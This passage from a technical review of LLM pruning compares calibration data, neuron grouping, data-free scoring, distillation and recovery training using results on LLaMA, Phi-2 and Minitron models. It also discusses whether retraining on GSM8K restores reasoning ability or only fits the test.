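Pruning different layers at different ratios accounts for well over half the gain. Functional grouping adds 0.2 to 0.6 points, about as much as chance differences between calibration samples could produce.

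A control experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the earlier warning about narrow data. When they scored each group using only tokens from its own cluster, accuracy at the 30% ratio fell to 55.9%, below that of ZipLM alone, so neurons evidently matter outside the contexts that characterise them.

Changing the calibration text worked about as well as grouping. With layer-specific ratios and instruction data from Alpaca, ZipLM reached 60.4% at a 30% ratio, slightly above FANG's 59.8% with WikiText2. However, its WikiText2 perplexity was worse, at 10.2 against 7.2.

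### Separating stable and unstable neurons

Liu and colleagues found that some neurons keep their importance rank when the corpus changes, while others shift a lot. Their structured pruning method, GPrune-LLM, scores each neuron on two corpora and groups neurons with similar weights and similar changes in rank. It then compares neurons only within their group. If a group has low scores and unstable ranks, the method uses the scores from whichever corpus gives more repeatable rankings. Finally, it trains a pruning threshold for each group, using next-token loss and the dense model's predictions. The whole procedure takes two to three hours on one A6000 GPU.

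Liu and colleagues checked whether the benefit came only from having a second corpus. They removed half of LLaMA2-7B using FANG's scores and tried three simple ways of adding PTB to WikiText2.

| Use of the calibration data | WikiText2 perplexity | PTB perplexity | Commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 only | 36.3 | 154.2 | 45.71 |
| Average the two scores | 43.0 | 115.9 | 42.18 |
| Average the two ranks | 50.3 | 144.7 | 42.77 |
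| Pool the texts | 42.9 | 114.2 | 42.04 |
| GPrune-LLM | 36.8 | 129.8 | 47.22 |

Pooling the two corpora lowers accuracy, though BoolQ may exaggerate the drop. GPrune-LLM uses the same corpora and raises accuracy by 1.5 points. BoolQ doesn't explain this gain, which grows to 2.5 points when BoolQ is excluded. Adding data is therefore not enough by itself, at least at this pruning ratio.

The comparison doesn't show that separate rankings are responsible, because only GPrune-LLM trains its thresholds. FLAP's scores give 41.5% accuracy, and training thresholds on top of them raises this to 44.9%, even with neurons grouped without regard to drift. Grouping neurons by drift adds 0.3 points, and choosing the more reliable corpus adds another 1.2. A fairer test would pool the texts and train the thresholds too.

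GPrune-LLM's advantage over FANG also depends on the pruning ratio. It is only 0.1 points at 20% and 30%. At 50%, both methods lose most of the dense model's margin over guessing, with GPrune-LLM keeping 42% of it and FANG 37%.

GPrune-LLM could also harm abilities outside these tests. It keeps more of the stable neurons than FLAP does, and fewer of the unstable ones. In the fifth of groups with the most drift, it keeps 35% of neurons, compared with 44% for FLAP. A neuron that matters only for code or a particular subject would also drift when the corpus changed, so GPrune-LLM could remove it. Liu and colleagues report only perplexity and commonsense scores, which wouldn't reveal the loss.

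### Combining general and task scores

When the intended tasks are known, a pruning method can combine importance scores from general and task-specific text. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* does this by comparing how strongly each input channel responds to the two kinds of text. If the responses are similar, the channel's weights get the sum of both scores. If the response to one kind is much stronger, the weights get only the score from that kind. The method can therefore keep a weight that matters to the task even if it is rarely used on general web text.

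A test of this on Qwen3-32B with Wanda used 128 samples of C4 and 128 training questions from MMLU, the medical exam MedQA and ARC. With half the weights removed (unstructured pruning), the average on those three tests rises from 67.3% to 68.4%, though MMLU falls slightly. With the 2:4 pattern, the average rises by 0.3 points. These gains are small even though the calibration data included questions from each test, and the experiment included no other tasks that could reveal losses.

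### Scoring without data

A method that uses no text can't favour the subjects of its calibration set. Weight size, the simplest data-free score, failed badly in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Behera, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *LILA*, look instead at a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. They delete one feed-forward neuron's row from the matrix of absolute weights and measure how much the distribution of singular values changes:

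score of neuron j = largest gap between F(t) and F₋ⱼ(t), over all t

F(t) is the share of singular values no larger than t, and F₋ⱼ(t) is the same share after the deletion.

Taken literally, this formula can hardly rank neurons. Deleting one row can lower each singular value, but never below the next-largest original value. With the 32 values the method uses, the gap is therefore 1/32 if any of them falls and zero otherwise, so almost every neuron should get the same score. Behera and colleagues estimate the singular values, so the actual rankings must come from estimation errors or from a detail that the formula leaves out. The rankings are evidently not random, because by one measure of distortion the method did 15 times better than random deletion on the small model Phi-2.

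The results are competitive on some models. Removing a quarter of the feed-forward neurons from LLaMA2-7B shrinks the whole model by 16%. The better data-free version then averages 57.8% on five commonsense tests, compared with 69.0% for the dense model and 55.5% for SliceGPT with WikiText2. It keeps about two-thirds of the dense model's margin over guessing. On Phi-2, it scores 57.5%, while PruneNet, which trains a separate network to choose neurons, scores 64.1%. A version with 16 calibration samples does slightly better on LLaMA2-7B at this ratio and slightly worse on Phi-2.

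Data-free scoring is most attractive when suitable text is unavailable or private. These experiments again cover only commonsense tasks, so they don't show that data-free scoring preserves a wider range of abilities. Any recovery training also still needs data. After pruning with LILA, training on Alpaca instructions gave scores up to 2.4 points higher than training on WikiText2.

### Recovery training and the distillation loss

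Calibration and scoring only determine which existing units to keep, while recovery training can adjust the remaining units to replace some of what the removed ones did. This training uses from a few million to about a hundred billion tokens.

Bonsai, from Kolawole, Dery and colleagues (2024), in *Everybody Prune Now*, belongs at the cheap end. It switches off many different random sets of heads and neurons, measures the model's performance each time, and fits a linear regression:

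minimise (1/n) × Σ (U_k − β · α_k)² + γ‖β‖

U_k is the performance in trial k, α_k lists which units were on, and β gives each unit's estimated contribution. There are far more units than trials (roughly 70,000 against 1,000 in one experiment), so the γ term is needed to select one solution. Because Bonsai doesn't use gradients, it needs only about 20 gigabytes of memory to prune LLaMA2-7B, compared with 80 to 160 for most gradient-based methods. Pruning takes up to four hours.

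Kolawole and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B and trained adapters on about 15 million tokens of C4. The resulting model averaged 50.6% on five tests, compared with 63.8% for the dense model, so it kept 54% of the dense model's margin over guessing.

They also use distillation, which trains the pruned model to imitate the dense one:

loss = next-token loss + λ × Σ D_KL(pruned model ‖ dense model)

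D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

Suppose the next word is "iron", and the dense model gives "iron" a probability of 0.6, "nickel" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. A pruned model might give "iron" 0.6, "nickel" 0.1 and everything else 0.3. Both models have the same next-token loss, because both give "iron" 0.6. But the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.1 × log(1/3) + 0.3 × log 3, or 0.22, so distillation, which reduces this divergence, also restores the knowledge that "nickel" is a plausible alternative.

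When Kolawole and colleagues removed half of LLaMA2-7B, its WikiText2 perplexity rose to 19.5, compared with 5.1 for the dense model. Recovery training with ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 10.4, and adding distillation reduced it to 8.9. But distillation can correct the pruned model only on the text in the recovery set, so a narrow set still leaves other abilities unrepaired.

### Continued pretraining on billions of tokens

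Xia and colleagues trained their Sheared LLaMA models on about 50 billion tokens after pruning. They noticed that the models recovered at different speeds on different kinds of text, so they changed the mixture during training:

lag of domain i = max(current loss − target loss, 0)

new weight of domain i ∝ old weight × exp(lag)

The target is either the dense model's loss or the loss expected of a fully trained model of the smaller size. If books and code each make up half the mixture, and the loss on books is 0.3 above its target while code has reached its target, the share of books rises to 57% and that of code falls to 43%. In practice, the procedure shifted training towards books and C4 and away from code.

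This targets the uneven damage that fixed data leaves, but it measures that damage by next-token loss. As the trivia results showed, average loss can be good while factual recall is poor. The domains are also coarse, so a lag in one subject can fail to show up in the average for web pages.

Training on 50 billion tokens after pruning doesn't guarantee recovery if most of the parameters have been removed. The 1.3-billion-parameter Sheared LLaMA model, which has about a fifth of LLaMA2-7B's parameters, scores 25.7% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, according to figures that Kolawole and colleagues quote.

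NVIDIA's Minitron models were pruned less than Sheared LLaMA and then trained on more tokens. The two that keep half of Llama-3.1-8B were each distilled on about 94 billion tokens. In NVIDIA's own tests, the version with fewer layers scores 58.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for the dense model. It keeps 84% of the dense model's margin over guessing, well below the 99% in von Rad and colleagues' test. NVIDIA lacked Meta's training data, so it first tuned the dense model on the distillation data to make it a better teacher on it. Sheared LLaMA and Minitron differ in their starting models, pruning ratios, losses and training budgets, so comparing them doesn't show which of these matters most.

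### Restoring an ability or teaching the test?

In the Bonsai study, one ability seems to return after pruning. Kolawole and colleagues removed 35% of Phi-2, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model, and trained the pruned model on 100,000 C4 sequences, about 0.2 billion tokens. They then repeated the training with 8,000 GSM8K examples added.

| Model | GSM8K | ARC-C | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
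|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Phi-2 | 54.8 | 61.1 | 74.4 | 75.1 | 44.5 | 58.1 |
| Pruned, trained on C4 | 6.4 | 47.4 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 42.2 | 40.5 |
| Pruned, trained on C4 and GSM8K | 27.7 | 45.6 | 68.8 | 64.5 | 42.6 | 41.0 |

Adding a little task data to the broad mixture more than quadruples the GSM8K score and hardly changes the others.

A pruned model that scores higher on GSM8K after retraining may not have recovered its mathematical reasoning. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so the model has probably seen nearly all of them, and the test problems have the same style and answer format. Some of the gain could come from learning that format. A different maths test would show whether the ability transfers. Giving the same training examples to the dense model and to a small model trained from scratch would show how much of the gain is new learning rather than recovery.

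In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) tested published N:M-pruned models, most of which had been retrained on a narrower dataset, GSM8K. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.9% on GSM8K, compared with 83.5% for the unpruned model. On ARC and CommonsenseQA, pruned models often wrote nonsense unrelated to the question.

Performance on related reasoning tasks also fell. The Llama model's average on sorting lists of numbers dropped from 60% to 16%. On altered versions of GSM8K problems, the pruned model kept 68% of its GSM8K score, while the unpruned model kept 80%. The pruned model scored zero on a test of judging other solutions to GSM8K problems, where the unpruned model scored 24. This suggests that the retraining prepared the model for GSM8K more than it restored general reasoning. But Srivastava and colleagues didn't give an unpruned model the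 same narrow retraining, which might also have ruined its answers to science questions.

### Is it better to train a small model from scratch?

A pruned model also has to compete with small models trained from scratch. After the C4 training, Kolawole and colleagues compared their 1.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-2 with Microsoft's slightly smaller Phi-1.5. Phi-1.5 averages 54.7% on the five multiple-choice tests, against 52.7% for the pruned model. It also leads by 3 points on MMLU and scores almost twice as high on GSM8K, with 12.4% against 6.4%.

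Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 on about 150 billion tokens, more than 700 times as many as the pruned model received after pruning. But the pruned model also benefits from the about 1.4 trillion tokens that Microsoft used to train Phi-2. Which model took less compute to train therefore depends on whether one counts Phi-2's training.

NVIDIA's first Minitron paper, from 2024, describes pruning a 15-billion-parameter model to produce models with 8 and 4 billion parameters. Producing each smaller model took up to 40 times fewer tokens than training it from scratch, and the reported MMLU scores were up to 16% higher. For someone who already has the large model, pruning is the better use of a limited training budget.

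Pruning saves much less compute when training the large model is included. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training all three models from scratch on the same number of tokens takes 15 + 8 + 4 = 27 units. With pruning, the large model still takes 15 units, but the other two take only about 0.3 together. This reduces the compute for the whole family by a factor of about 1.8, the saving NVIDIA reports. A developer who wanted only the 8-billion-parameter model would use about 15.2 units to train and prune the large model, but 8 to train the smaller one directly.
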